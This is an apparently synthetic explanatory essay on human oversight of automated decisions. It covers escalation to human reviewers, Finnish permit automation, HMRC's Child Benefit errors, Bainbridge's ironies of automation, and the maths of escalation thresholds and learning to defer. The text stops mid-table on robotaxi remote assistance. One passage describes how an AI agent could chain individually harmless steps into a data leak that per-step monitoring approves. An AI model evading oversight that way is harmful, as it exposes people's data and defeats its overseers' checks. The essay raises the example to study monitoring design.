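# Human oversight of automated decisions: who handles the complex cases, and how cost pressure widens what counts as routine

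## Human review of automated decisions and the argument for it

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions that an official or employee would otherwise make, such as whether to grant a permit, pay an insurance claim or stop a benefit. Many organisations automate only part of this work, letting the software decide ordinary cases and pass difficult ones to a member of staff. Human oversight is the general term for the staff's role in this arrangement. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), defines it as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. How much that involvement amounts to depends on details that the general term leaves out.

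### A residence permit, step by step

A student from abroad who has a place at a Finnish university applies for a first residence permit on Enter Finland, the immigration service's website, by filling in a form, attaching the documents, paying the fee and proving their identity. Software then compares the application with the legal requirements, following rules that the immigration service wrote. If the application meets them all, the system grants the permit at once, according to the Finnish Immigration Service's *Automated decision*, and the decision states that it was automatic and whom to contact with questions. An application that is incomplete or needs clarification goes to a specialist. The system can only grant permits, so a person makes every refusal. In some cases, a specialist checks a requirement and the system still issues the decision.

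Until October 2023, the Finnish Immigration Service did not fully automate any permit decisions. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, the software checked the straightforward requirements, sent any that called for discretion to a specialist, and drafted a decision that a specialist then had to validate. Full automation was largely possible technically but lacked a legal basis. New rules came into force on 1 May 2023, according to Finnish Customs. Under the amended Administrative Procedure Act, in the text from Finlex (2003), the state's legal database, an authority may decide a matter automatically only if nothing in it calls for case-specific consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. Unless the decision simply grants what a person asked for, that person must be able to demand a correction free of charge, and the authority may not automate its response.

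A routine case is one that an organisation lets the system decide without a person looking at it first. A complex case calls for human judgment because it is uncertain, unusual, contested, high-stakes or hard to reverse. Escalation means passing a case from the system to a person, and the reviewer is the specialist who receives it.

Because "routine" describes what the organisation does with a case and "complex" describes the case itself, a complex case can go through as routine, and when that happens nobody sees it.

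### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Engineers and regulators describe a person's role in terms of a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information and acts on it. A human is in the loop if a person must act before the decision takes effect, on the loop if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, and out of the loop if the system acts without any human input.

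Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) used this scheme to classify robotic weapons and added a qualification that applies well beyond weapons. It counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. One of its examples is C-RAM, an American system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. The robotics writer Peter Singer, whom Human Rights Watch quotes, said the operator has half a second to override it, which leaves a formal veto but very little chance to use it.

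The same three positions appear in commercial guidance. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission, gives satellite navigation as an example of a human on the loop, because the system plans the route and the driver can change it. It advises organisations to choose a position mainly by the probability and severity of harm, while also considering whether the harm is reversible and whether human involvement is feasible. One of its examples is the ride-hailing company Grab, which makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute and keeps people out of the loop. Grab's reasons were that nobody could review allocations at that speed, that customers would lose time and money if people tried, and that a poor allocation seldom hurts anyone. Only the last reason bears on whether an allocation needs human judgment, since the other two would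 apply even if the stakes were high.

A single label such as "human in the loop" seldom fits a whole system. A specialist used to be in the loop for every Finnish student permit application but is now in the loop only for those that are escalated. The American insurer Lemonade (2021) says that it never lets AI reject a claim and that human investigators review the claims its software flags. Dimension Labs' *Lemonade Insurance Analysis*, citing the company's annual report for 2025, puts the share of claims resolved without any human involvement at roughly 55%. A company in this position can accurately advertise either that a person is involved in every rejection or that more than half of its claims are handled without one.

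### Who picks the cases that a person sees

The loop vocabulary describes when a person can act but not how a case comes to their attention, which differs a good deal between common arrangements.

When every output is reviewed, a person checks each draft decision, so nobody chooses which cases get human review. The Finnish Immigration Service worked this way before 2023. This approach takes the most staff time. Its weakness is that reviewers may develop automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it.

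Under escalation, the system selects cases for human review using rules or a threshold that its makers set. Reviewers see fewer cases and can in principle spend longer on each, but they cannot catch errors in cases the system never sends them.

With appeal, the affected person chooses whether a human reviews the decision after it is made. This is the cheapest arrangement for the organisation, because most people do not appeal. But a person has to notice the error first, and people may not know when to complain if they do not understand how a decision came about, a concern raised in a University of Helsinki release carried by India Education Diary's *Empowering Citizens*. Not responding can also have legal effect. Kela, the Finnish benefits agency, automatically issues some proposed decisions on student aid, which become final unless the student requests a review. Appeals also miss most mistakes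 in the affected person's favour, since hardly anyone contests them.

Organisations sometimes add sampling, in which staff review a selection of finished decisions. The EDPS considers this practical where volumes are high, but notes that the harm may already have happened by then and that people outside the sample get no direct protection. Unlike escalation, sampling can show how often the system is wrong on cases that were not escalated.

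These arrangements combine. Finnish law relies on escalation before the decision and appeal after it, and drops the review of every output.

### The argument in four premises

The case for escalation begins from the fact that human attention is scarce. Ordinary cases do not need it, the reasoning goes, so an organisation should spend it on the cases that do. The Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making* gives the Finnish agency's version in a few lines: automation speeds things up and leaves employees time for customer service and for tasks that require case-by-case consideration. Few people would quarrel with that as an aim. For it to follow that people remain meaningfully involved wherever their judgment matters, however, four things have to be true:

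1. The system can tell routine cases from complex ones.
2. The complex ones reach a person.
3. That person judges them well.
4. The line between routine and complex stays where the organisation set it, unless evidence supports moving it.

The first two premises can fail separately. In the EDPS's example, a system that checks eligibility for welfare should recognise a claimant whose income records conflict with the declared income, or whose hardship is undocumented, and hand the claim to an officer. The system may miss the conflict, which is a failure of premise 1. It may also register high uncertainty but decide anyway, because nobody built a mechanism for handing the claim over. The EDPS lists the belief that systems will transfer atypical cases to people as a flawed assumption about oversight, largely for this reason.

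Premise 3 is about the reviewer. Sending every complex case to a specialist may not improve any of the decisions if the specialist has only two minutes per file or expects trouble for disagreeing with the computer.

Premise 4 concerns drift, which is widening the routine category over time without evidence that the resulting errors are acceptable. The Finnish Immigration Service began with exchange students and university degree students because their applications rarely require individual assessment. It aims to extend automation to other "standard cases", meaning applications that it judges must always have the same outcome. The extension may be sound, and the premise requires only that somebody check beforehand what errors it will bring.

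Small shortfalls in the first three premises multiply, even if the result at each stage looks good on its own. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system recognises 90 of every 100 complex cases, that 90% of those reach a reviewer with time to look, and that reviewers decide 90% of these correctly. Then only about 73 of the 100 complex cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73) receive the sound human judgment that human review is meant to provide. The software may decide some of the others correctly by itself.

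Each premise needs its own kind of evidence. The next section covers whether anyone can draw a stable line between routine and complex cases, and the one after it covers the thresholds and mechanisms that bring a case to a person. Three sections then deal with the reviewer's judgment, covering automation bias, fatigue and loss of skill, and the conditions, including legal ones, that make involvement meaningful. The section on cost pressure and the four documented cases that follow it address whether the line stays where it was drawn. The final section weighs the results together.

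### Why the argument attracts

Escalation appeals to people for different reasons. For managers, it saves money. Reviewing N cases at c each costs N × c, while escalating only a share e of them costs e × N × c. At Lemonade's reported figures, e is at most about 0.45. Automated decisions are also fast. Claims Journal (2017) reported what Lemonade called a record, a claim for a stolen $979 parka. In three seconds, the insurer's claims bot checked the claim against the policy, ran 18 anti-fraud algorithms, approved it and sent payment instructions to the bank. Public agencies present the savings more gently. Kela says it can move the freed resources to customer advice and support.

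Escalation means that regulators, and anyone else who has to defend the system in public, can point to a responsible person. A refused student can find an official behind the refusal. Every Finnish citizenship application still has an official responsible for processing it, even where software produces the decision. This is politically very convenient, because automation can be permitted without appearing to abandon anyone to a machine. In some areas, the law requires human oversight anyway.

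The argument appeals mainly because it offers both lower cost and retained responsibility. But both depend on e. Lowering e saves money but also shrinks the share of decisions that a person has actually considered, and an organisation can keep lowering it without changing how it describes its oversight. The EDPS also warns of the opposite abuse, in which the person is there mainly to take the blame when the system fails.

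### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic objection to this division of labour comes from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft flight decks. In the systems it considers, automatic control runs the process in normal conditions and an operator takes over in abnormal ones, so the abnormal cases are in effect escalated to a person.

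Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as possible and leave operators whatever they could not work out how to automate. She called the result "an arbitrary collection of tasks", often with little thought given to supporting the person who must do them. Her explanation of why people get the hard cases is less flattering than the usual one, which is that people are good at them.

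Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and have to correct. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic system may perform like a novice when taking over. Knowledge fades in much the same way, since people retrieve what they use often and learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Something has usually gone wrong by the time an operator takes over, so the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than average.

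Operators who only monitor are no better placed. Vigilance studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Also, if the organisation installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no clear basis for judging its decisions. Bainbridge called monitoring under these conditions "an impossible task".

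Bainbridge concluded that automation can make the difficult parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts. Bainbridge also argued that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person, may therefore need the greatest investment in training. Business cases for escalation tend to omit this expense. The paper's remedies included simulator practice and a short period of manual control in every shift. Bainbridge expected some readers to find the second suggestion laughable.

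This argument applies only partly to an office that handles permits or claims. The paper relies on other people's studies, and much of it concerns physical control and emergencies that unfold in seconds or minutes. A permit specialist can usually put a file aside and think, and Bainbridge granted that people without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers". An officer with a full queue of escalated files also gets plenty of practice at difficult cases, much as operators who face frequent alarms stay practised. The point about knowledge transfers better. Officers who handled every kind of application learned what an ordinary one looks like, which helps them recognise a strange one. A newcomer who sees only the escalated files has to judge them without that background.

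## What makes a case routine or complex

The argument for escalation needs a system that can tell routine cases from complex ones. That would be easier if complexity were one thing, but the word covers five properties, which often occur together. Each can also occur without the others, as in these invented cases:

| Property | A case that has it without the others |
|---|---|
| Uncertain answer | A handwritten digit on a survey form could be a 1 or a 7. |
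| Rare facts | A 104-year-old applies for a library card that is open to every resident. |
| High stakes | A company moves £50 million between two of its own accounts, as it does every week, and could move it back the next day. |
| Irreversibility | A clinic texts a patient an appointment reminder, which it cannot unsend. |
| Contested values | A library has to choose whether the next copy of a popular novel goes to whoever has waited longest or to a reader who is housebound. |

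In a calculation of expected harm, reversibility is part of the stakes, so the transfer is not really high-stakes if the company can take it back. But reversibility also affects when a person is needed. A reviewer can correct a large reversible mistake afterwards, so appeal or sampling may be enough, whereas a decision that could cause an irreversible mistake needs a person beforehand. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for deciding how far to automate the work of AI models that build and defend software, lists severity and reversibility separately. It ranks reversibility as the most important criterion because reversibility "converts an error into a cost".

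Users seem to make a similar distinction. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied students using an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools). The task the researchers had framed as highest-stakes scored much like the low-stakes ones. In a different task, students withdrew trust and wanted to confirm the action first, plausibly because its effects were irreversible or visible to outsiders. The tasks differed in several ways at once, so the study cannot show which property mattered.

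### What a confidence score measures

Many systems attach a confidence score to each answer, which estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The score measures uncertainty but none of the other four properties. For example, a clinic's software may assign 99% confidence to an appointment time, but the text message still can't be recalled once it is sent.

Rarity is the property that people most easily confuse with uncertainty. Engineers often treat low confidence as a sign that an input is unfamiliar, which Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue is a mistake in principle in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs learns whatever features separate the two, so it may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them if the aeroplane shares those features. A blurred photograph of a cat is familiar but uncertain. Measuring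 how far an input lies from the training data, as the model represents it, has a related weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether this distance would identify dogs as unfamiliar. It scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because the network's training had not required it to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

Scores are also an imperfect guide to uncertainty itself. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and asked for a probability with every answer. They graded the probabilities with the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Guessing at random and always stating 25% gives an expected score of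 0.1875 (0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25²), and five models did worse. The best two scored 0.103, about the same as the single human volunteer, who scored 0.105.

Good scores on short questions do not seem to carry over to long tasks. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), AI agents halfway through long tasks reported 77% confidence on average, but 31% of the tasks succeeded. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of engineering work, every model forecast a score 13 to 40 points higher than it got.

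A model that overestimates its chances of success can still rank cases in a useful order. The model in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) estimated its chance of resolving each of 87 open mathematical conjectures at 62% on average, and resolved nine. But in a randomly chosen pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher score about 71% of the time. An organisation could use such scores to decide which cases to check first, but not to estimate how many errors to expect in the rest.

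Some designs measure more than confidence. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) proposes escalating a case if its situation appears too rarely in past records, if the next step is too unpredictable, or if too much money is involved. The formula does not account for whether a decision can be reversed or whether it involves contested values.

*CATWAY* (2026), a method for robots, uses a language model's answers to estimate the probabilities that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. The operator supplies a table of penalties for each kind of mistake, and the robot executes, asks or refuses, whichever has the lowest expected penalty. Whether the robot acts without asking therefore depends partly on the operator's penalties, so two operators could get different behaviour from the same robot, instruction and probabilities.

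### Cases that look ordinary

All these methods rely on recorded facts, which may not include the one that decides the case. In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, used flight data to look for parents who had moved abroad and were no longer entitled to Child Benefit. According to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, some people had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home over the land border with the Republic of Ireland. The data showed the flight out but no return, so these families looked like ordinary emigrants.

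HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants while it asked them for evidence. More than 8,000 of them were eligible, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*. HMRC said that staff, not software, made each suspension. But before suspending payments, staff no longer checked whether the claimant was still earning wages in Britain, a check that had removed 12% of matches in the pilot.

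Hospitals use the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, calculated from nine inputs, to judge how urgently a patient with gastrointestinal bleeding needs care. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 emergency patients into 669 groups whose members had identical inputs. No formula that uses only those inputs can separate patients within a group, yet doctors' decisions about whom to admit still tended to match who came to harm. The doctors had presumably noticed something the inputs left out. Most groups held only a handful of patients, so the researchers could not tell which groups benefited from a doctor's judgment.

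*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) points out that an expert can have information that no algorithm could capture and still predict worse than the algorithm overall, so having such information does not mean the doctor should decide alone. Any score calculated from the nine inputs is the same for everyone in a group, so it cannot identify which of those patients to escalate to a doctor.

Another kind of case consists of steps that are harmless individually. Suppose an AI agent opens a customer list, saves it as a file, compresses the file and uploads it to a file-sharing site. Office workers do each of these things every day, but together they may amount to a data leak. A system that judges each step separately can approve all four. *The Stochastic Gap* distinguishes the share of steps that need no person from the share of whole cases that need none, and the two can differ a lot. If 95%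 of steps need nobody and a case has ten independent steps, only about 60% of cases (0.95¹⁰) run from start to finish without a person. Neither share shows whether the steps in a case are harmful in combination, so somebody has to decide whether to review each step or the whole task. Complex tasks do not always get more human attention, and one finding covered later is that AI agents' complex tasks had less human involvement than simple ones.

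The upload command is the same whether a file goes to the company's backup server or to a public website. An organisation that classifies actions by command will either interrupt every backup or let a leak through. To tell the two apart, it has to look at the destination, the contents and who asked. CATWAY does something like this by assessing each instruction together with a description of the scene, including the people present and the safety rules. An instruction that is clear when one person gives it can be unsafe when it comes from someone without the authority to give it.

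Some choices that look purely technical also settle a question of value. HMRC's pilot looked for absences over the previous 12 months, but the rollout covered five years. HMRC told the National Audit Office that nobody had planned this change and that it noticed only after the rollout had begun. The date range determined how old a gap in someone's travel record could be and still put their family's income in doubt. Whether to suspend payments before or after asking the family was a similar choice, because it determined whether the family or the taxpayer bore the cost of the doubt. *A Tale of Two Automated States*, a chapter on administrative law, argues that automating policy design will require authorities to decide explicitly on objectives, boundary conditions and preferences. HMRC's date range was one such boundary condition.

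### Where the discretion goes

Officials used to settle many of these questions case by case. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called these officials street-level bureaucrats, meaning public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion, or freedom to decide within the rules. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced how that discretion changed when Dutch agencies brought in computers.

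Officials who awarded student grants once knew most applicants and sometimes rang to ask how they were doing. The agency began to mechanise in the mid-1960s, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's decision. Under a 1986 law, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. Later, students began entering the data themselves, and the remaining staff worked mainly on the software or at help desks. They call this a system-level bureaucracy, in which an official looks at an individual case only if the student objects.

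Before 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Afterwards, cameras recorded the offence, a computer issued a fixed fine, and the law no longer allowed anyone to reduce it for a missing sign.

Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion survived this change but moved to the system designers, lawyers and IT experts who turn legislation into decision trees. They choose definitions and decide what vague terms mean, and each choice applies to everyone. The designers of the student grants system chose one reading of the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court rejected it.

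The argument rests on two Dutch cases and covers only large agencies that apply legal rules to thousands of files. Within that limit, it has held up well. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. Officials handled the rest, often because the software had flagged possible fraud. In child benefit, they also handled cases with an international element, such as a birth abroad, where data were missing or the law was too complicated or expensive to program.

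Whether a case counts as complex depends partly on the cost of programming, which is not a property of the case. A birth abroad counts as complex at this agency partly because nobody has written the code for it, and it could become routine once somebody does. These officials are in much the same position as the operators Bainbridge described, who were left with whatever designers could not automate.

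### The case for fixed categories

Bovens and Zouridis acknowledge that officials sometimes used their discretion unfairly. A department head once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. Officials sometimes gave women smaller grants because they could sew their own clothes. Software that applies one rule to everybody avoids such decisions, and Zouridis and colleagues credit it with making large agencies fairer as well as faster.

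Evidence about accuracy also suggests that adding a person does not always make a decision safer. Alur and colleagues note that even simple algorithms have often predicted better than experts, a finding that goes back to at least 1954. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when software supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred when it supported only part, because officials relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis suggest that screen-level bureaucracy, where an official presses a button, may be the worst of the three arrangements.

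Fixed categories are easiest to defend when the rule includes everything that ought to matter and the record contains it. A rule that ignores cars and sewing is an improvement, because they ought not to matter, but the Dutch rule also ignores a missing road sign, which should. A driver who had no way of knowing the limit gets the same fine as one who did. This is consistent, but it treats unlike cases alike, and Bovens and Zouridis call it a form of arbitrariness that comes from excessive rigidity.

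Consistency also spreads mistakes, because a faulty rule harms everyone it covers and not just the people who come to one prejudiced official's desk. Australia's Robodebt scheme for recovering welfare debts caused harm in this way. In principle, a faulty rule is easier to repair than an official's prejudice, because a court can strike it down once for everybody, but someone has to find it first. In the two Dutch agencies that Zouridis and colleagues describe, the decision rules were virtually untraceable, and even IT experts could not separate them from the rest of the administrative process.

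### Who decides, and who can object

Operations staff, analysts and policy staff at HMRC decided to drop the early wage check at a workshop in May 2025. The check required judgment, and HMRC thought it was too complicated for the temporary staff it was using. HMRC told the National Audit Office that those at the workshop had felt empowered to decide at their level. No senior official was responsible for the whole scheme. The board that had approved the data sharing did not hear about the change, and its rules did not require HMRC to report it.

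An affected parent could ask HMRC to reconsider the decision on their own claim, but had no comparable way to challenge what the workshop had decided for everyone. Even correcting a single record can be hard. Zouridis and colleagues found that staff could not delete some withdrawn decisions from the Dutch systems and could only add a note that the entry was wrong. The Dutch agency that collects traffic fines at first left its telephone number off the penalty notices because it did not want people to contact it.

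Bovens and Zouridis proposed remedies including hardship clauses, citizen panels to review the system, and a guarantee that staff will assess a person's situation on request. They also wanted agencies to publish their decision trees. Of these remedies, publication would probably help people most in contesting a category, because they could object to the category before it harmed them. Fraud departments would object, with some reason, that publication also shows cheats what to avoid.

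HMRC restarted its checks in March 2026. It restored the early wage check, excluded Northern Ireland claimants travelling to Ireland, and gave people a month to prove their eligibility before it suspended payments. A parent who had flown out of Belfast and come home through Dublin could have lost the benefit without warning in autumn 2025, but would have had time to explain in spring 2026. The journey and the gap in the record were the same, and only HMRC's view of what it could safely treat as routine had changed. Calling a case routine is therefore partly an organisational decision, and an organisation can decide wrongly even when it describes the case correctly.

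## How a system decides when to hand a case to a person

HMRC decided at a workshop what it would treat as routine. Many automated systems instead use an escalation threshold, and a case goes to a person if its predicted error or risk is above that value. The best threshold depends on how often the system and the reviewer are wrong, how serious the mistakes are and what a review costs.

### The threshold rule

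The reasoning goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked out in 1970 when a pattern-recognition machine should decline to classify an input instead of guessing. Engineers call this choice the reject option.

Let p be the chance that the system decides a case wrongly and L the cost of a wrong decision. Leaving the case to the system then costs pL on average. Sending it to a reviewer costs c for the review, plus hL for the reviewer's own mistakes, where h is the reviewer's error rate. The organisation should automate the case when

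pL ≤ c + hL,

and dividing both sides by L gives the threshold:

p ≤ c/L + h.

Chow assigned a single fixed cost to every rejection. Splitting that cost into c and hL shows how much it depends on the reviewer being right.

If a review costs $10, an error costs $200 and reviewers get 4% of cases wrong, the threshold is 10/200 + 0.04, or 9%. Suppose 10,000 cases arrive. The system has a 1% chance of error on 8,000 of them, 10% on 1,500 and 30% on the remaining 500. With these invented figures, four policies compare as follows:

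| Policy | Cases reviewed | Expected errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automate everything | 0 | 380 | $76,000 |
| Review only the 30% cases | 500 | 250 | $55,000 |
| Review the 10% and 30% cases (9% threshold) | 2,000 | 160 | $52,000 |
| Review everything | 10,000 | 400 | $180,000 |

At the 9% threshold, the system and the reviewers each make 80 errors. The reviews cost $20,000 and the 160 errors cost $32,000.

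Reviewing everything costs the most and produces the most errors, because on the 8,000 easy cases it replaces software that is wrong 1% of the time with people who are wrong 4% of the time. The two cheapest policies cost almost the same. Reviewing the 1,500 cases in the middle saves only $3,000, but it prevents 90 errors. A manager who looks at the total cost has little reason to care which policy is in force, even though the choice matters to the people affected by those errors.

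The figures also show that the error rate rises as the system automates more cases. It gets 1% of its decisions wrong when it keeps 80% of the cases, 2.4% when it keeps 95%, and 3.8% when it keeps them all. Any system that ranks its cases sensibly will show this pattern, because the last cases it takes on are the ones it handles worst. An organisation can choose how many cases to automate, but it needs better predictions to reduce errors without automating less.

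Whether review is worthwhile depends heavily on h, the reviewers' error rate, which an organisation can learn only by checking its reviewers' work. The 1,500 middle cases are worth reviewing only if reviewers get fewer than 5% of them wrong. Cases that are hard for software may well be hard for people too. If reviewers got 6% of this group wrong, a review would cost $22 per case, compared with $20 for leaving it to the system.

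Raising L lowers the threshold, but never below h, which is 4% here. If an error costs $20,000 instead of $200, the threshold falls to 4.05%. So the rule never sends a person a case that the person is more likely than the system to get wrong, however terrible a mistake would be. Many people would still want a person to decide whether to take a child into care. Their reasons would have to concern something other than expected error, such as responsibility or the right to be heard, which the formula leaves out.

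### Calibration

The rule depends on p, but the system can only estimate it. The estimates are calibrated if they match how often the system is wrong. For example, a calibrated system is wrong in about 10% of the cases where it estimates a 10% chance of error.

Suppose the software in the example halves every risk, so that it reports 5% for the 10% cases and 15% for the 30% cases. The order of the cases is unchanged, so a test of ranking would not detect the error. But the 1,500 middle cases now fall below the 9% threshold, so the system decides them itself, and total expected errors rise from 160 to 250. The organisation would also expect only 115 errors among the automated cases and get 230.

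Engineers can often correct inaccurate estimates by comparing past ones with outcomes, so that a reported 5% is treated as 10%. This requires outcomes for automated cases. An organisation that learns of errors only from its reviewers has no outcomes for the cases they never saw, so it has to sample finished decisions to get them. It also has to repeat the comparison when the incoming cases change.

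Language models have the same difficulty when they judge whether to ask for help. In *Last Step Matters*, for example, the overconfident agents had an implied p of 23% halfway through their long tasks, when the true figure was 69%. The effect of this error depends on the threshold. If checking a half-finished task costs $10 of somebody's time and the other figures stay the same, the threshold is 9%, so an agent with an implied p of 23% still asks for help. If the check costs $60 of an engineer's time, the threshold is 34% and the agent carries on. Overconfidence therefore does more damage where human attention is expensive, which is also where people most want agents to work alone.

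### Errors that no reviewer sees

At the 9% threshold, half of the expected errors in the example are on cases the system was confident about, so even perfect reviewers would not prevent them. Sending all the easy cases to the existing reviewers would increase errors from 80 to 320.

Calibration does not help here either, because it only guarantees that the estimates are right on average. Suppose that 7,900 of the 8,000 easy cases have a 0.5% chance of error and the other 100 have a 40% chance. This produces about 80 errors, so the reported 1% is correct for the group. But about half of those errors fall on 100 people, who may share something the system does not record, like the families who flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin.

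Sampling can find such people, but reviewers' own mistakes make this harder. If staff check a random 400 of the 8,000 easy cases, they should expect about four real errors. Reviewers who are wrong 4% of the time would also object to about 16 correct decisions, so most of their objections would be mistaken. An audit of confident decisions therefore needs more careful checking than ordinary review, perhaps by two people working separately, and costs more per case. Appeals can sometimes reveal a pattern of errors sooner.

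### Learning to defer

The basic rule uses one error rate for all reviews. But people are better at some cases than others, and the cases they are good at may not be the ones the software tends to get wrong. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed training the system to account for the reviewer's strengths and weaknesses, which they called learning to defer. In the notation used here, h becomes h(x), the reviewer's error rate on cases like x, and the system keeps a case when p(x) ≤ c/L + h(x).

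With the same $10 and $200 as before, this changes the outcome for two of these three invented cases:

| System's chance of error | Reviewer's chance of error | 9% threshold | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | Person | Person (costs $14, against $20 for the system) |
| 10% | 15% | Person | System (costs $20, against $40 for a person) |
| 7% | 1% | System | Person (costs $12, against $14 for the system) |

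In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag combined deciding cases and deciding when to hand them to a person into a single training problem. Their classifier can output "give this to the person" as one of its answers, and it is trained on past cases for which both the expert's decision and the correct answer are known. They proved that, with enough data, their training objective leads to the best division of work between the classifier and the expert.

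The system can hand over the cases that people handle better without an explanation of why they do better. For example, with the gastrointestinal bleeding patients described earlier, it could in principle learn to send doctors every patient in the groups where doctors had done better.

Getting enough data is difficult, and most of those groups were too small. The estimates also go out of date when reviewers leave or their workload changes. Once the system handles a type of case itself, people stop deciding those cases, so the organisation stops learning how well people would have decided them.

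If there are only enough reviewers for 1,000 of the 10,000 cases in the base example, the organisation should rank the cases by how much a review saves. A review saves $42 for each of the 500 riskiest cases and $2 for each of the 1,500 in the middle. Reviewers should therefore see all of the riskiest cases and 500 of the middle ones, which leaves 220 expected errors instead of 160. The limit has the same effect as raising the price of a review from $10 to $12, the point at which reviewing a middle case no longer saves anything.

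This ranking works only if the organisation can see all the cases before it chooses. When cases arrive one at a time, it has to set the threshold in advance based on how many it expects, and a surge can leave reviewers with far more cases than they can handle.

### Giving the reviewer the system's answer

Both rules assign each case to the system or to a person. Many organisations instead let a person decide with the system's prediction on the screen, hoping to combine the two. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested this with professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They varied whether the radiologists received an AI prediction and whether they received contextual information about the case. On average, the contextual information improved performance but the AI predictions did not.

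The researchers traced the missing benefit to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of what they already knew. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and a radiologist notices a shadow that raises the odds to four to one, or 80%. The AI also reports odds of four to one. If the AI relied on different evidence, the radiologist should multiply the two odds to get 16 to one, or 94%. If it relied on the same shadow, its prediction adds nothing and the odds remain four to one, so a radiologist who treats it as independent will be much too confident.

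Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless people can correct these mistakes, the best design gives most cases to either a person or the AI alone, and few to a person assisted by AI. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz reached the same conclusion in the 2026 version. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Alex Moehring suggested two ways to make AI assistance work better. Organisations could train people to reason better about probabilities, or developers could train the AI to concentrate on information the person is not already using. An AI trained that way might be less accurate by itself but more useful to a radiologist.

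*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, examines the effects of the second mistake as AI improves. If people combined their own information with the AI's correctly, they would always add something, and full automation would never be the most accurate choice. If they ignore the overlap between the two, the AI alone does better than either a person or a person with AI once it is capable enough. This happens as soon as the AI becomes more accurate than the person if the overlap is severe, but the AI has to be some way ahead if the overlap is moderate. These comparisons concern performance, and counting the cost of the person's time would lower the level of capability at which full automation becomes the better choice.

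The closest thing to a direct test of an escalation threshold is a fact-checking experiment. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) compared ways of dividing claims between people and an AI that estimates the probability that each claim is true. An estimate near 0% or 100% is confident and one near 50% is uncertain, so an escalation policy has two cut-offs, with people judging the claims in between. The plan for the second round, registered in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), called for 2,000 participants, each judging eight claims under each of several information conditions, so that the researchers could compare performance across conditions for the same person as well as between people.

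The best policy automated the claims on which the AI was confident and gave people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's estimate. But showing people the estimate added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the claims this way. This makes sense, because the AI has least to offer on the claims that reach people. People again gave the AI too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident.

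The last finding is a problem for the threshold rule because it means that h depends partly on what the system shows the reviewer. An organisation that measures its reviewers' accuracy on unaided cases and uses that figure in the formula may set the threshold in the wrong place.

In routine fact-checking, the evidence supports automating the cases where the system is confident, for accuracy as well as cost. Deciding a benefit claim is different because the facts that matter may not be in the file.

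### What makes a robotaxi ask

Robotaxis are taxis that drive themselves with nobody at the wheel. When one meets something unusual, it can contact a member of staff, often hundreds of miles away, through an arrangement called remote assistance. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven American companies how theirs worked. The replies from Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and from several robotaxi companies describe quite different arrangements:

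| Company | When the vehicle contacts a person | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
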